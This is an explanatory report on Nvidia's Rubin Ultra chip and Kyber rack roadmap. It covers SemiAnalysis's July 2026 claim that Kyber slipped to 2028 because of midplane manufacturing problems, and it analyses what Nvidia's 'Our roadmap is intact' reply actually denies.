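# Nvidia's July 2026 denials of Rubin Ultra and Kyber delays

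## What had Nvidia promised for Rubin Ultra and Kyber before July 2026?

Rubin Ultra is an AI processor that the American chip designer Nvidia announced in March 2025 for the second half of 2027. Kyber is the cabinet-sized rack in which Nvidia planned to connect 144 of these processors so that they work as one computer. Cloud companies and AI laboratories buy such racks in large numbers and construct buildings with the power and cooling the racks need, so they have to know years ahead what will arrive and when.

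On July 5, 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed from 2027 to 2028. An Nvidia spokesperson replied the next day, "Our roadmap is intact," and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, followed with remarks to investors later that week and in Tokyo on July 15. The roadmap is the list of products and dates that Nvidia shows its customers. Whether it was intact depends on what was in it, which is complicated because between March 2025 and May 2026 Nvidia redesigned the rack, added other ways to buy the chip, and twice changed how it counts its processors.

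### Dies, packages and racks

A die is a single piece of processor silicon. Chipmaking machines cannot print a die beyond a certain size, so to make a larger processor Nvidia places two or more dies side by side, adds stacks of fast memory, and sells the assembly as one package. This package is what most people mean by a GPU (graphics processing unit). Rubin, the GPU for 2026, has two compute dies per package. Rubin Ultra has four, each 800 square millimeters, and 16 memory stacks with a combined capacity of one terabyte, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026). Its stated speed is 100 petaflops, or 100 quadrillion calculations a second, in a compact four-bit number format. SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie, Nishball et al., 2025) lists half that speed, 50 petaflops, for Rubin.

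A large AI model needs many packages at once, and they have to exchange data constantly. Nvidia's current rack design, Oberon, joins 72 of them. In a March 2026 technical post on the Vera Rubin product family, Nvidia described that year's Oberon rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. It has 18 compute trays with four Rubin packages each, 36 Vera general-purpose processors, and nine switch trays. The trays lie flat in a stack, connected at the back by some 5,000 copper cables. The cables carry NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. Each package can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second over NVLink, and Nvidia quotes a total of 260 terabytes a second for the rack.

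Engineers call a set of GPUs that NVLink joins this closely a scale-up domain, because software can treat the set as one big GPU. Slower networks link the domains to each other. A larger domain can run a large model faster, so Nvidia has wanted to enlarge it with each generation, but distance limits its size. Huang put the useful reach of copper at "a meter or two" in his March 2025 speech, transcribed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. Optical links over glass fiber reach farther but cost more. By Huang's figures, one plug-in optical transceiver draws 30 watts and costs about $1,000, and a very large cluster needs six for every GPU, or 180 watts and $6,000. Huang was pricing the slower network between domains, but the power and expense of optics also give Nvidia a reason to keep each domain on copper for as long as it can. To enlarge a domain on copper, Nvidia has to pack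 more GPUs within a meter or two of one another.

### How Kyber differs from Oberon

Kyber fits more GPU packages into a rack by standing the compute sleds upright, "like books on a shelf," as Nvidia puts it. According to Glenn Lockwood, whose website keeps detailed notes on supercomputer hardware, the version that Nvidia exhibited in March 2026 had two chassis per rack, 18 sleds per chassis, and four GPU sockets per sled. That makes 144 packages per rack, twice the Oberon count. Each sled also had two Vera processors, for a total of 72 per rack.

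Kyber also replaces Oberon's cable bundles with a midplane, a large circuit board standing upright in the middle of the rack (Nvidia also calls it the orthogonal backplane). Compute sleds plug into its front and switch blades into its back, and copper inside the board connects them. Each chassis has one midplane. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, SemiAnalysis's account of the March 2026 show, counted 12 switch blades with six switch chips each, or 72 chips. The bandwidth figures support that count. Each Rubin Ultra package sends 14.4 terabits a second into the NVLink network, so 144 packages send 2,073.6, which is also the total that 72 switch chips can handle at 28.8 each. Lockwood guessed that there were half as many switch blades, which would provide only half the bandwidth needed unless each chip were twice as fast. Patel and colleagues cautioned that they were describing prototypes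 and that Nvidia would redo the design for Rubin Ultra. The midplane is also very hard to manufacture, and that difficulty was the central issue in the July dispute.

Kyber also differs from Oberon in how it is powered. Oberon racks distribute electricity internally at 54 volts. Nvidia explained in a May 2025 post that, at this voltage, a one-megawatt rack draws so much current that it needs up to 200 kilograms of copper bar to carry it, and the power supplies would fill the space meant for the computers. Nvidia therefore designed Kyber for 800 volts of direct current, which the building has to supply. Customers who expect Kyber have to order different electrical equipment well before the racks exist, while those who expect Oberon can keep building much as before.

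### The first date, March 2025

Nvidia presents its roadmap each spring at GTC, its conference in San Jose, California. On March 18, 2025, Huang promised Vera Rubin for the second half of 2026 and Rubin Ultra for the "second half of '27". In the Rev transcript, he described Rubin Ultra as a whole machine, "NVLink 576", with 600 kilowatts and 2.5 million parts per rack. Later in the speech, he equated six megawatts with ten Rubin Ultra racks. He offered no other rack for the chip, so the date covered both. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* identified the rack as Kyber, and *GTC 2025* (2025), Nvidia's running blog from the conference, gave the second half of 2027 for "systems built on Rubin Ultra". Feynman, the next generation, was due in 2028, according to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025).

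Huang also said Nvidia was sharing its roadmap dates so far ahead because customers have to line up land, power, capital and engineers two or three years in advance. Nvidia was therefore asking customers to spend money based on those dates, which matters when judging how much weight to give them.

There was reason for caution even then. The Kyber rack on the show floor was a test vehicle with Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia had not yet settled the architecture.

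The number in NVL576 counts dies. Until that day Nvidia had counted packages, so the Blackwell rack was called the NVL72 because it joined 72 of them, although each contained two dies. In the keynote Huang called this a mistake and announced that from Rubin onward every die would count as a GPU. The next Oberon rack, still with 72 packages, thus became the Vera Rubin NVL144 (72 packages × 2 dies), and the Kyber rack became the Rubin Ultra NVL576 (144 packages × 4 dies). SemiAnalysis called the change "Jensen math" and predicted that everyone would find it annoying. Nvidia's own conference blog mistakenly listed the NVL144, a Rubin machine for 2026, as a Rubin Ultra one.

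### Kyber gets a year of its own

Two months later, in the May 2025 post on power, Nvidia wrote that full-scale production of 800-volt data centers would coincide with "NVIDIA Kyber rack-scale systems in 2027". Because the statement was about Kyber and the data centers for it, Nvidia could not fulfill it by shipping Rubin Ultra in another rack. The statement was still on Nvidia's website in November 2026.

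Nvidia repeated the 2027 date in October 2025 at the summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware. It said in a single sentence that Kyber, "the successor to NVIDIA Oberon", would house 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs "by 2027". Nvidia presumably meant "in 2027", since the chip was not due until the second half of that year.

By then, other companies were acting on it. Foxconn was building a 40-megawatt data center in Taiwan to run on 800 volts. CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Oracle and Together AI were designing for the same voltage, and the server maker HPE announced products to support Kyber. Nvidia named all of them in the October post, which suggests that the 2027 date was firm enough for others to rely on.

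The October post also mixes two ways of counting GPUs. When it was published, Nvidia was counting dies and called the 2026 rack the Vera Rubin NVL144, the name Fritts used in *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What's Next for Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories*. Nvidia later went back to counting packages, renamed the rack Vera Rubin NVL72, and edited the post to match, with a note about "a branding change". It did not update the Kyber figure, so the page now lists 72 Rubin GPUs, counted as packages, and 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, counted as dies. Kyber holds twice as many packages as Oberon and four times as many dies, although the page's figures suggest it holds eight times as many GPUs.

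### March 2026: Kyber on stage

Huang gave Kyber its fullest public showing at GTC on March 16, 2026. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote, he describes the parts of "one giant computer": a Rubin Ultra compute node that slides in vertically, the midplane that receives it, and the NVLink switch that plugs in from behind. The hardware on stage was real but incomplete. As heise online observed, covers hid the places where the Rubin Ultra GPUs would go, presumably because no finished samples existed. That fits Huang's remark later in the speech that the chip "is taping out", the stage when engineers send a completed design to the factory to make the first silicon.

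The 2025 Kyber prototype had four chassis and 72 thin blades with two GPU packages each, while the 2026 version had two chassis and 36 sleds with four packages each. Both designs held 144 packages, the same number as the rack Huang had announced. Lockwood had the impression that Kyber had lost half its density, probably because a placard at the 2025 show advertised "up to 16 GPUs" per blade. Sixteen dies on each of 72 blades would be 1,152 dies, or 288 packages, and SemiAnalysis had seen signs in 2025 that Nvidia was considering a Kyber rack of that size. Nvidia did not restate the power requirement, and Lockwood could not tell whether the 600 kilowatts still applied.

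The larger change was in the roadmap around Kyber. Huang now offered Rubin Ultra in the old rack as well. Customers who "wanted to not change anything" could stay with Oberon and simply take the new chip. They could also join several Oberon racks with optical links into a domain of 576 GPUs. Nvidia set the options out in its technical post on Vera Rubin:

- NVL72, one Oberon rack of Rubin Ultra
- NVL144, one Kyber rack, on its own
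- NVL576, eight Oberon racks with copper inside each and optical connections between them, which Nvidia called the flagship

Kyber would "first be introduced" with Rubin Ultra. It would then be the foundation for Feynman, in a machine of eight Kyber racks called NVL1152. The Decoder reported the same eight-rack arrangements that week, so the announcement included them from the start.

In 2025, Rubin Ultra and Kyber shared a release date because Kyber was the only rack planned for the chip. From March 2026, Nvidia could meet its date of the second half of 2027 for Rubin Ultra by delivering the chip in Oberon racks, even if it shipped no Kyber racks. But a reader of the March post would have expected Kyber to arrive with Rubin Ultra, since Nvidia listed it as one of the three options and gave no hint that it would come a year after the others.

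Nvidia had a working prototype of its flagship, the Rubin Ultra NVL576, but the prototype, named Polyphe, used older Blackwell-generation hardware. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to produce the NVL576 only in low volume for testing, though Nvidia had not announced this. If that estimate was right, Kyber was the only Rubin Ultra machine with a domain larger than 72 GPUs that customers could have expected to buy in quantity.

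Nvidia was also vaguer about dates than before. Huang gave no date for Rubin Ultra or Kyber while demonstrating the rack or going through the roadmap, and the technical post gave no year for Kyber or the NVL576 either. In the trade press, Heise online wrote that Rubin Ultra would come from the second half of 2027, and Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (2026) said Kyber would arrive in Vera Rubin Ultra, "targeted for 2027". Both match what Nvidia had announced in 2025, and nobody covering the conference seems to have thought the year had changed.

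### What the NVL numbers count

With the return to counting packages, two names that Nvidia had already used for one machine passed to another.

| Name | In the 2025 roadmap | In the March 2026 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | One Oberon rack of Blackwell: 72 packages, 144 dies | One Oberon rack: 72 packages, with 144 dies for Rubin or 288 for Rubin Ultra |
| NVL144 | One Oberon rack of Rubin: 72 packages, 144 dies | One Kyber rack of Rubin Ultra: 144 packages, 576 dies |
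| NVL576 | One Kyber rack of Rubin Ultra: 144 packages, 576 dies | Eight Oberon racks of Rubin Ultra: 576 packages, 2,304 dies |

The Kyber racks of 2025 and 2026 are therefore the same size under different names. Their performance figures also match. Nvidia claimed 15 exaflops for the NVL576 in 2025, and heise online gave the same figure for the 144-GPU system in 2026. At 100 petaflops a package, 144 packages come to 14.4 exaflops, close to the quoted 15. The new NVL576, with four times as many packages, would reach 57.6 exaflops.

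Kyber did not shrink from 576 GPUs to 144. An NVL576 delivered in 2027 would not fulfill what Huang announced in March 2025, because under the present naming it would contain no Kyber rack. Getting either point wrong distorts the July argument.

### Taipei, and the fine print

Nvidia's last big product event before the dispute was GTC Taipei, which ran from late May into early June 2026. In its main release there, dated May 31, Nvidia (2026) announced that Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production" and that production shipments would begin "this fall". The March post had already described the NVL72 rack as "in full production" and on track to ship in the second half of the year, so Nvidia was using the phrase loosely. Fall is within the second half, so the stated date had not slipped, though Huang's Tokyo remarks would later raise the question of how many racks Nvidia then shipped. The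 release does not mention Rubin Ultra or Kyber. That proves little, since the release was about the 2026 product, but Nvidia did pass up a chance to repeat the 2027 date five weeks before SemiAnalysis disputed it.

The release ends with a legal disclaimer in which Nvidia offers unfinished products on a "when-and-if-available" basis, keeps sole discretion over their timing, and asks readers not to take its statements as a commitment or promise. Legally, Nvidia had probably promised nothing. But it had urged customers to plan land and power around its roadmap, so it can't reasonably use the disclaimer as an answer when asked whether the roadmap still stands. Whether the roadmap was "intact" should be judged against the public statements Nvidia had given customers to plan with.

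### What stood on July 5, 2026

- Vera Rubin: production shipments to begin in the fall of 2026. Nvidia set this date in the Taipei release of May 31, 2026, within the "second half" that Huang had announced in March 2025.
- Rubin Ultra, the chip: second half of 2027. Huang gave the date in the keynote of March 18, 2025, as Rev transcribed it, and heise online reported the same half-year in March 2026.
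- Kyber, the rack: 2027. Nvidia attached the year to Kyber by name in May 2025, and Nvidia did so again in October 2025, with Rubin Ultra inside.
- Kyber's debut: with Rubin Ultra, as the 144-package NVL144. Nvidia wrote this in March 2026, without a year.
- The other two forms of Rubin Ultra, NVL72 and NVL576, both in Oberon racks: also from the March 2026 post, also without a year.
- Feynman: 2028, from the March 2025 roadmap as Futuriom reported it. In the keynote of March 16, 2026, Nvidia's transcript shows, Huang assigned Kyber racks to this generation too.

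## What did SemiAnalysis report, and why would one circuit board hold up a rack?

SemiAnalysis published its report as a thread of six posts on X on July 5, 2026, when it was already the morning of July 6 in Asia. The first post, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), began "MASSIVE DELAY". 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, went through the whole thread. Its substance comes down to five claims:

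1. The Kyber NVL144 rack is more than 12 months late and will not arrive until 2028, because its midplane is still hard to manufacture.
2. Nvidia has cancelled the NVL72x2, a stopgap that would have placed two Oberon racks back to back and joined them with copper NVLink. Cloud providers had objected to it.
3. The NVL576, the system of eight Oberon racks joined by optical links, will probably slip as well or ship only in low volume. It depends on co-packaged optics (optical links built into the same package as the switch chip), which are not ready.
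4. Nvidia has cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version with about half the real-world performance.
5. Nvidia has "no proven solution" for enlarging Rubin Ultra's scale-up domain.

Claim 1, the Kyber delay, is the one Nvidia's answers have to address, because Nvidia had specifically given 2027 as the year for Kyber. Rubin Ultra was due in the second half of 2027, so a delay of more than 12 months from then would push Kyber to the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Nvidia had scheduled Feynman for 2028, so Kyber might then be used more for Feynman than for Rubin Ultra. The claim does not apply to the 2026 Vera Rubin racks, which use the Oberon design.

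Nvidia had never announced the NVL72x2, so the cancellation in claim 2 would not break a public promise. But if the claim is true, Nvidia was looking for an alternative to Kyber some time before July, which suggests that its own engineers doubted Kyber would be ready on time. SemiAnalysis said customers resisted the NVL72x2 because of its "odd design and heavy operational burden", as quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. Placing two racks back to back would presumably block technicians' access to the cables and cooling hoses, and a fault in one rack could stop both.

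Nvidia had dropped a two-rack design before. Its planned Blackwell-generation NVL36x2 spread 72 GPUs over two racks, and Tom's Hardware relayed an analyst's report that Nvidia had cancelled it to concentrate on single racks. A cancelled rack can come back if a large enough customer wants it. Nvidia's partners built the NVL36x2 anyway, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026).

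The NVL576 forecast in claim 3 was not new, since SemiAnalysis had described the system in March as a low-volume test product. Nvidia's prototype used ordinary plug-in optics, but Patel and colleagues had concluded from an earlier Blackwell concept that plug-in parts made such a machine too expensive to be commercially viable, which left co-packaged optics as the alternative. By mid-June, SemiAnalysis warned that 2027 shipments of co-packaged optics would fall below market expectations and that mass production might not begin until 2028 or 2029. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site relaying another outlet's summary, lists the reasons as poor yields in connecting the optical parts, the difficulty of integrating them with the switch chip, and cost.

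Claim 5 is a deduction from the three rack claims. With no Kyber, no NVL72x2 and no NVL576 in volume, the largest Rubin Ultra domain on sale in 2027 would be a single Oberon rack of 72 packages. The word "proven" allows for the possibility that a few customers will still get an NVL576. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to make up the difference by selling many more Oberon racks, with both Rubin and Rubin Ultra.

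### The two-die Rubin Ultra

The chip change in claim 4 had been reported earlier than the rest of the thread. By April 1, 2026, about two weeks after Huang's keynote, the Taiwanese news outlet Ctee had reported that Rubin Ultra would go back to two dies. Wccftech and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* both covered that report. By mid-June, Mujtaba had collected more such reports in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors*, with the analyst Jeff Pu among the sources. SemiAnalysis published its own version on June 30 and repeated it in the July 5 thread.

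All of them blame manufacturing. SemiAnalysis cited "manufacturing execution concerns", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. Nvidia's supplier TSMC mounts a GPU's dies and memory stacks on a shared base, using a packaging method called CoWoS-L. A package with four large dies has a much bigger base. According to TweakTown, heat and mechanical stress bend this base in several directions until the dies lose proper contact with the material underneath.

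The reports differ on how much the change would reduce performance. TweakTown and Mujtaba expected Nvidia to keep the planned performance by placing two-die packages in pairs on the circuit board, a "2+2" arrangement. SemiAnalysis wrote that performance would fall by about half. Both could be right, because SemiAnalysis was describing one package and the earlier reports a whole board. But the board keeps its performance only if Nvidia fits twice as many packages on it. Mujtaba counted four Rubin Ultra GPUs per Kyber sled, the same number Nvidia showed in March, which would mean eight dies per sled instead of the planned 16. A full Kyber rack would then have 288 dies instead of 576, and at half the stated speed per package it would reach about 7.2 exaflops instead of 14.4.

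Memory per package would shrink too, from the planned terabyte to about half a terabyte, because the two-die version has eight memory stacks instead of 16. Mujtaba also reported that Nvidia was moving to stacks with 12 layers of memory instead of 16. Eight of those stacks would hold 384 gigabytes, a third more than the ordinary Rubin's 288.

Mujtaba's article should be read with care because it also lists September 2026 as the start of mass production for "Rubin Ultra", which must mean the ordinary Rubin. Still, several outlets had reported the two-die change months before SemiAnalysis did, and it is better supported than the Kyber claim. The two problems are also separate, because a two-die Rubin Ultra can ship in an Oberon rack, and Kyber would need its midplane whichever chip Nvidia put in it.

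### What the midplane has to do

The midplane carries all the NVLink traffic in a Kyber rack. In March, Patel and colleagues counted 72 high-speed connections from each Rubin Ultra package to the midplane, each a pair of copper lines that carries 200 gigabits a second in both directions at once. The rack has 72 switch chips, each with 144 of these connections. That works out to one connection between every package and every switch chip, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch.

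The whole rack has 144 × 72, or 10,368, pairs. Each of Kyber's two midplanes is a single circuit board that carries half of them, or 5,184 pairs. An Oberon rack has about that many cables, so each board has to do the job of Oberon's entire cable bundle.

The board is complicated because its connections cross. The 72 pairs from each package have to spread out to 12 switch blades, crossing the routes from other packages on the way. Copper lines on the same layer would touch where they cross, so engineers have to put them on different layers, with insulation and shielding between them, which makes the board thick.

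Nvidia had reasons to accept this. Copper avoids the power use and cost of optics, and ServeTheHome, which photographed the 2025 prototype, listed better reliability as another advantage. The site also noted that older blade servers used midplanes, but designers usually had to cut holes in them to let cooling air through. Kyber uses liquid cooling, so Nvidia can fill that space with wiring.

Replacing the board with cables would take upward of 20,000 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of trade analyses. 龙, citing an unnamed technical analysis, added that the cables would raise the rack's weight by more than 30 percent and weaken the signals badly. The Miami Herald's *Nvidia's reported AI delay gives rivals an opening* credits the cable and weight figures to SemiAnalysis itself. The cable count is about twice the 10,368 pairs that follow from SemiAnalysis's March figures. The two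 figures are consistent if each cable carries data in only one direction, since 144 packages with 144 cables each would need 20,736. Even 10,000 cables would be double the number in an Oberon rack, and Nvidia would have to fit them into a cabinet with twice as many GPUs.

### Why the board is hard to make

The published specifications come from trade analyses, not from Nvidia. The analyses that Tom's Hardware drew on describe three 26-layer sections laminated into a single 78-layer board close to a square meter in area. The copper traces, the thin lines that carry signals, are no more than 25 micrometers apart, and 龙 gives the same limit for their width. A human hair is about three times as wide. According to 龙, the insulation combines quartz fabric, PTFE (the plastic best known as Teflon) and a laminate of the grade the industry calls M9. Tom's Hardware adds that impedance must stay within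 a 5 percent tolerance for signals in the class of 448 gigabits a second.

The trade analyses probably arrived at a signal speed of 448 gigabits per second by adding the two directions together. Patel and colleagues wrote in March that Nvidia had not managed to double its lane speed to 448 gigabits in one direction. The lines run at a raw rate of 224 gigabits each way, of which about 200 is useful data. That is a little less demanding than the 448 figure suggests, but still at the edge of what circuit boards can do.

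The Kyber midplane is unusual because it combines many layers, very fine lines and a very large area. Layer count alone probably isn't the obstacle, since I-Connect007, a circuit-board trade publication, reports boards of up to 104 layers in M9-class materials elsewhere in the Rubin generation.

The layers of a circuit board are harder to align when the board is large. The manufacturer etches copper patterns onto thin sheets, stacks them with insulation between them, and bonds the stack under heat and pressure. It then drills holes and plates them with copper to connect the layers. Each hole has to hit its target on every layer it connects, but the sheets stretch and shrink by different amounts as they heat and cool. If one layer ends up 0.01 percent shorter than its neighbor, a point a meter from where the two line up is off by 100 micrometers, four times the width of a 25-micrometer trace.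 A misplaced hole can miss its connection or short-circuit two signals. Building the board from three sections helps because the manufacturer can test each section before using it, but the finished sections then have to be aligned with one another and pressed again.

Even a perfectly aligned board weakens the signals that pass through it. Copper resists the current, the insulation absorbs some of the energy, and both losses grow with frequency and distance. Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age* describes how designers of fast systems turned to cables because even short traces on a board lost and distorted too much of the signal. Nvidia moved to cables with Oberon and is going back to a board with Kyber.

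There were signs in March that Kyber had little signal strength to spare. Patel and colleagues noted that Nvidia ran copper "flyover" cables above the board in Kyber's switch blades, from the switch chips to the midplane, because the distance was too long for traces. Nvidia was also telling suppliers to prepare for attaching the cables directly to the chip package, to reduce the loss further. This makes the 25-micrometer figure odd, because narrow traces lose more signal than wide ones, although more of them fit on a layer. Perhaps the figure applies only to the crowded areas around the connectors.

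Changes in impedance, roughly the ratio of voltage to current in a signal traveling along a trace, also cause trouble because they reflect part of the signal. Impedance depends on the width of the trace, the thickness of the copper and the distance to the layers above and below. A 5 percent step reflects about 2.4 percent of the voltage, which is tolerable once, but the reflections add up over many steps. Because Nvidia sends data both ways on the same pair at the same time, they also overlap with the incoming data. To stay within tolerance, the manufacturer has to control the width of each trace very closely, since an error of 2.5 micrometers is a tenth of the width of a 25-micrometer trace.

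The drilled holes also disturb signals. In a guide to boards for 224-gigabit signals, I-Connect007 recommends minimizing layer changes and using small holes that join only nearby layers instead of holes that run through the whole board. This advice is hard to follow in a 78-layer stack, where a signal may have to pass dozens of layers to reach its trace. I-Connect007 also accepts only insulation with a dissipation factor of 0.002. This factor measures how much signal energy the material turns into heat. Materials with such low loss tend to be hard to work with. Quartz fabric wears out drill bits, and PTFE is soft and bonds poorly.

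All of this shows up in the yield, the share of boards that come out usable. Yields multiply from step to step. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a board has to survive four steps (making the sections, bonding them, drilling and plating, and attaching the connectors) and that 80 percent survive each one:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Only 41 of every 100 boards would be usable, enough for 20 racks at two boards each. If the manufacturer could raise the yield of each step to 95 percent, 81 boards would be usable, so moderate improvement at every step can make the process workable. Nobody outside the project has published the real yields, so it is hard to judge from the engineering alone whether Nvidia needed another three months or another year.

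The number of connections raises the risk of a defective board in the same way. If each of a midplane's 5,184 pairs had a one in 10,000 chance of a defect, again an invented figure, about 40 percent of the boards would have at least one. A factory can test cables individually before assembly and discard the bad ones cheaply, but a fault inside a laminated board usually means scrapping the whole board and the work that went into it.

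Kyber can't ship with a weaker midplane the way a rack can often ship with a slower memory chip or a different power supply when the original part causes trouble. Every link between GPUs runs through the midplane, and the sleds, switch blades and connectors are all shaped and positioned to fit it. Going back to cables would mean redesigning most of the rack.

Cables have caused problems too. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, a SemiAnalysis article from July 23 (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), recalled that Oberon's copper backplane had many reliability problems when Nvidia began producing it for Blackwell, and that Nvidia worked hard to fix them. Nvidia has therefore shown that it can get a difficult interconnect into mass production. But it was debugging Oberon while shipping it, which it can't do with a midplane that factories cannot yet make in quantity.

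### How strong is the evidence?

The engineering makes a delay plausible but doesn't show that one happened, so readers had to trust SemiAnalysis. In 龙's account of the thread, the firm named no board maker, customer or Nvidia employee as a source for the Kyber delay, and it gave no yield figures or test results. When SemiAnalysis reported slow production of a rack from Nvidia's rival AMD, it based its conclusion on engineering analysis and "supply chain checks", which are inquiries among the companies that make the parts and assemble the machines. The Kyber report probably has a similar basis. SemiAnalysis knew of an unannounced product and why customers rejected it, which suggests contacts among cloud companies or suppliers.

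People in the industry have some reason to trust SemiAnalysis. Longport, an investment platform, says AI companies, cloud providers and hedge funds widely use the firm's research, and SemiAnalysis claims more than 180,000 subscribers. Besides its newsletter, the firm sells detailed models of the AI hardware industry, including forecasts of chip shipments, memory and data-center construction. One model itemizes the parts of the Vera Rubin NVL72, including the firm's estimates for circuit boards, laminates and connectors. Another tracks Rubin shipments by quarter.

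SemiAnalysis therefore had a commercial interest in the story. A delay to Kyber changes the outlook for the companies that make its boards and laminates, and 龙 notes that the thread ended with the consequences for memory, circuit-board and server manufacturers. Investors in those companies are likely buyers of SemiAnalysis's models. Paying clients may also hear such news first. In their March article, Patel and colleagues noted that the firm had long ago described, in one of its paid models, the design fault that made a chip from Groq, another AI chip company, fail. Dramatic reports attract customers, but SemiAnalysis also sells forecasts to large companies, and falsely reporting that the industry's most closely watched rack was a year late would have hurt its business.

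SemiAnalysis also does not seem hostile to Nvidia. The Next Web reported that the firm expected Nvidia's data-center computing revenue to come in 20 percent above Wall Street's forecasts for the second half of fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. Kyber was not due by then, so the forecast is consistent with the reported delay. In its March article, SemiAnalysis had listed the Kyber NVL144 as a Rubin Ultra product without any warning about its date, and had discussed joining two Kyber racks with copper into an "NVL288". By mid-June, according to Coinlive, it was saying that Nvidia's large-scale shipments of 800-volt power equipment had moved to 2028 and that suppliers for Rubin Ultra and Kyber would face schedule pressure. Kyber needs that equipment, so the firm had been moving toward the July claim for some weeks.

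Despite the volume of news coverage, there was little independent confirmation of SemiAnalysis's report. Tom's Hardware, The Next Web, ServerNews and The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* all credit the 2028 date to SemiAnalysis, and the Miami Herald's article cites another news service that was itself citing SemiAnalysis.

The Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES was better placed than most to check, because many of Nvidia's suppliers are in Taiwan. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported on July 7 that supply-chain sources there thought the issue was unlikely to alter Nvidia's chip roadmap, its market position or the server supply chain. Those sources played down the consequences of a delay but did not deny it, and a rack can be delayed without changing the chip roadmap. Three days later Li (2026), in *PCB midplane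 snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, again attributed the report of a manufacturing problem to SemiAnalysis and included Nvidia's denial.

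## What did Nvidia's spokesperson say on July 6, and what does the sentence deny?

Nvidia first responded to SemiAnalysis on Monday, July 6, 2026, when an unnamed spokesperson told reporters, "Our roadmap is intact." The statement came by email and reached American media around the middle of the trading day, according to 李's Wallstreetcn article *英伟达回应新一代AI服务器系统延期发布传闻*.

Posts on X give a closer estimate of how quickly Nvidia replied, because each post's ID number encodes when it was posted. SemiAnalysis began its thread at 5:00 p.m. New York time on Sunday, at the end of a holiday weekend. By noon on Monday, the CNBC host Jim Cramer had told followers that an intact roadmap "means buy", and an account that relays financial headlines posted the news at 12:12 p.m. Nvidia therefore replied within 19 hours.

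At least two newsrooms, Tom's Hardware and Bloomberg, seem to have heard from Nvidia directly. Tom's Hardware added the statement to its story at 4:10 p.m. Pacific time, about seven hours after Cramer's post. Bloomberg also received a response, according to XTB's *Delays at Nvidia* (2026), a broker's note from the same day. CNBC may have been a third, but TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026), a Taiwanese report that drew on CNBC's coverage of the dispute, did not specify who had received Nvidia's answer.

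Nvidia does not appear to have issued a fuller statement. Tom's Hardware sent follow-up questions and got no further details. 李 noted that Nvidia disclosed nothing about Kyber's progress and did not confirm any delay. On July 15, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* still quoted the same four words from the spokesperson, which do not include Kyber, Rubin Ultra, SemiAnalysis or a year.

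Some accounts of the same denial date it July 7 because of the time difference. Noon on Monday in New York is midnight in Beijing and Taipei, so the news reached Asia in the first minutes of Tuesday. 新浪网's *英伟达回应AI服务器架构延后的报道* (2026) appeared at 7:29 that morning, and Tu published in Taipei at 10:23. One American article, Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors* (2026), also has the later date. It appeared on Wccftech at 1:35 a.m. New York time on Tuesday.

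### What an intact roadmap could mean

When Tom's Hardware published the reply, it said it could not tell whether Nvidia meant its original roadmap, with the original hardware and delivery dates, or one it had already revised. In its July 15 article, Tom's Hardware suggested that Nvidia might instead mean it would deliver the products on its roadmap, but not necessarily on the announced dates. It concluded that the statement "neither confirms nor denies" the SemiAnalysis report.

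That leaves three possible meanings, and they conflict with very different amounts of what SemiAnalysis had claimed.

| Does the statement contradict this claim? | If every announced product keeps its date | If the products survive but dates may move | If Nvidia meant a roadmap it had already revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber slips to 2028 | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia cancelled the NVL72x2 | No | No | No |
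| NVL576 slips or ships in low volume | The delay, but not the low volume | No | No |
| Nvidia cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra | Only if the roadmap includes specifications | Only if the roadmap includes specifications | No |
| No proven way to enlarge Rubin Ultra's scale-up domain | In substance, yes | No | No |

If every announced product ships on schedule, Kyber will ship in 2027 and SemiAnalysis's main claim is false. Its claim about the scale-up domain would then be mostly false too. "No proven solution" could have been literally true, since Kyber was still unproven in July 2026, but customers would have been able to buy a 144-package domain the following year.

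The NVL576 is less clear because Nvidia had not given it a year of its own or promised a quantity. A delay beyond 2027 would arguably break the roadmap, but having only a handful of test machines in 2027 would not. The NVL72x2 makes no difference under any of the three meanings because it was never on the public roadmap.

For the chip, what the sentence denies depends on whether a roadmap covers specifications as well as names and dates. If Nvidia sold a two-die Rubin Ultra in late 2027, it would keep the announced name and date, but each package would have half the announced silicon. Tom's Hardware evidently counted hardware as part of the roadmap, and a customer who had planned a data center around the announced performance would probably agree.

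If Nvidia meant only that it had not cancelled the products, it hardly disagreed with SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis had reported that Kyber would be late, not that Nvidia was abandoning it. The four-die Rubin Ultra was the only announced product that SemiAnalysis said Nvidia had cancelled, so that is the only one of the five claims that could conflict with the denial if read this way.

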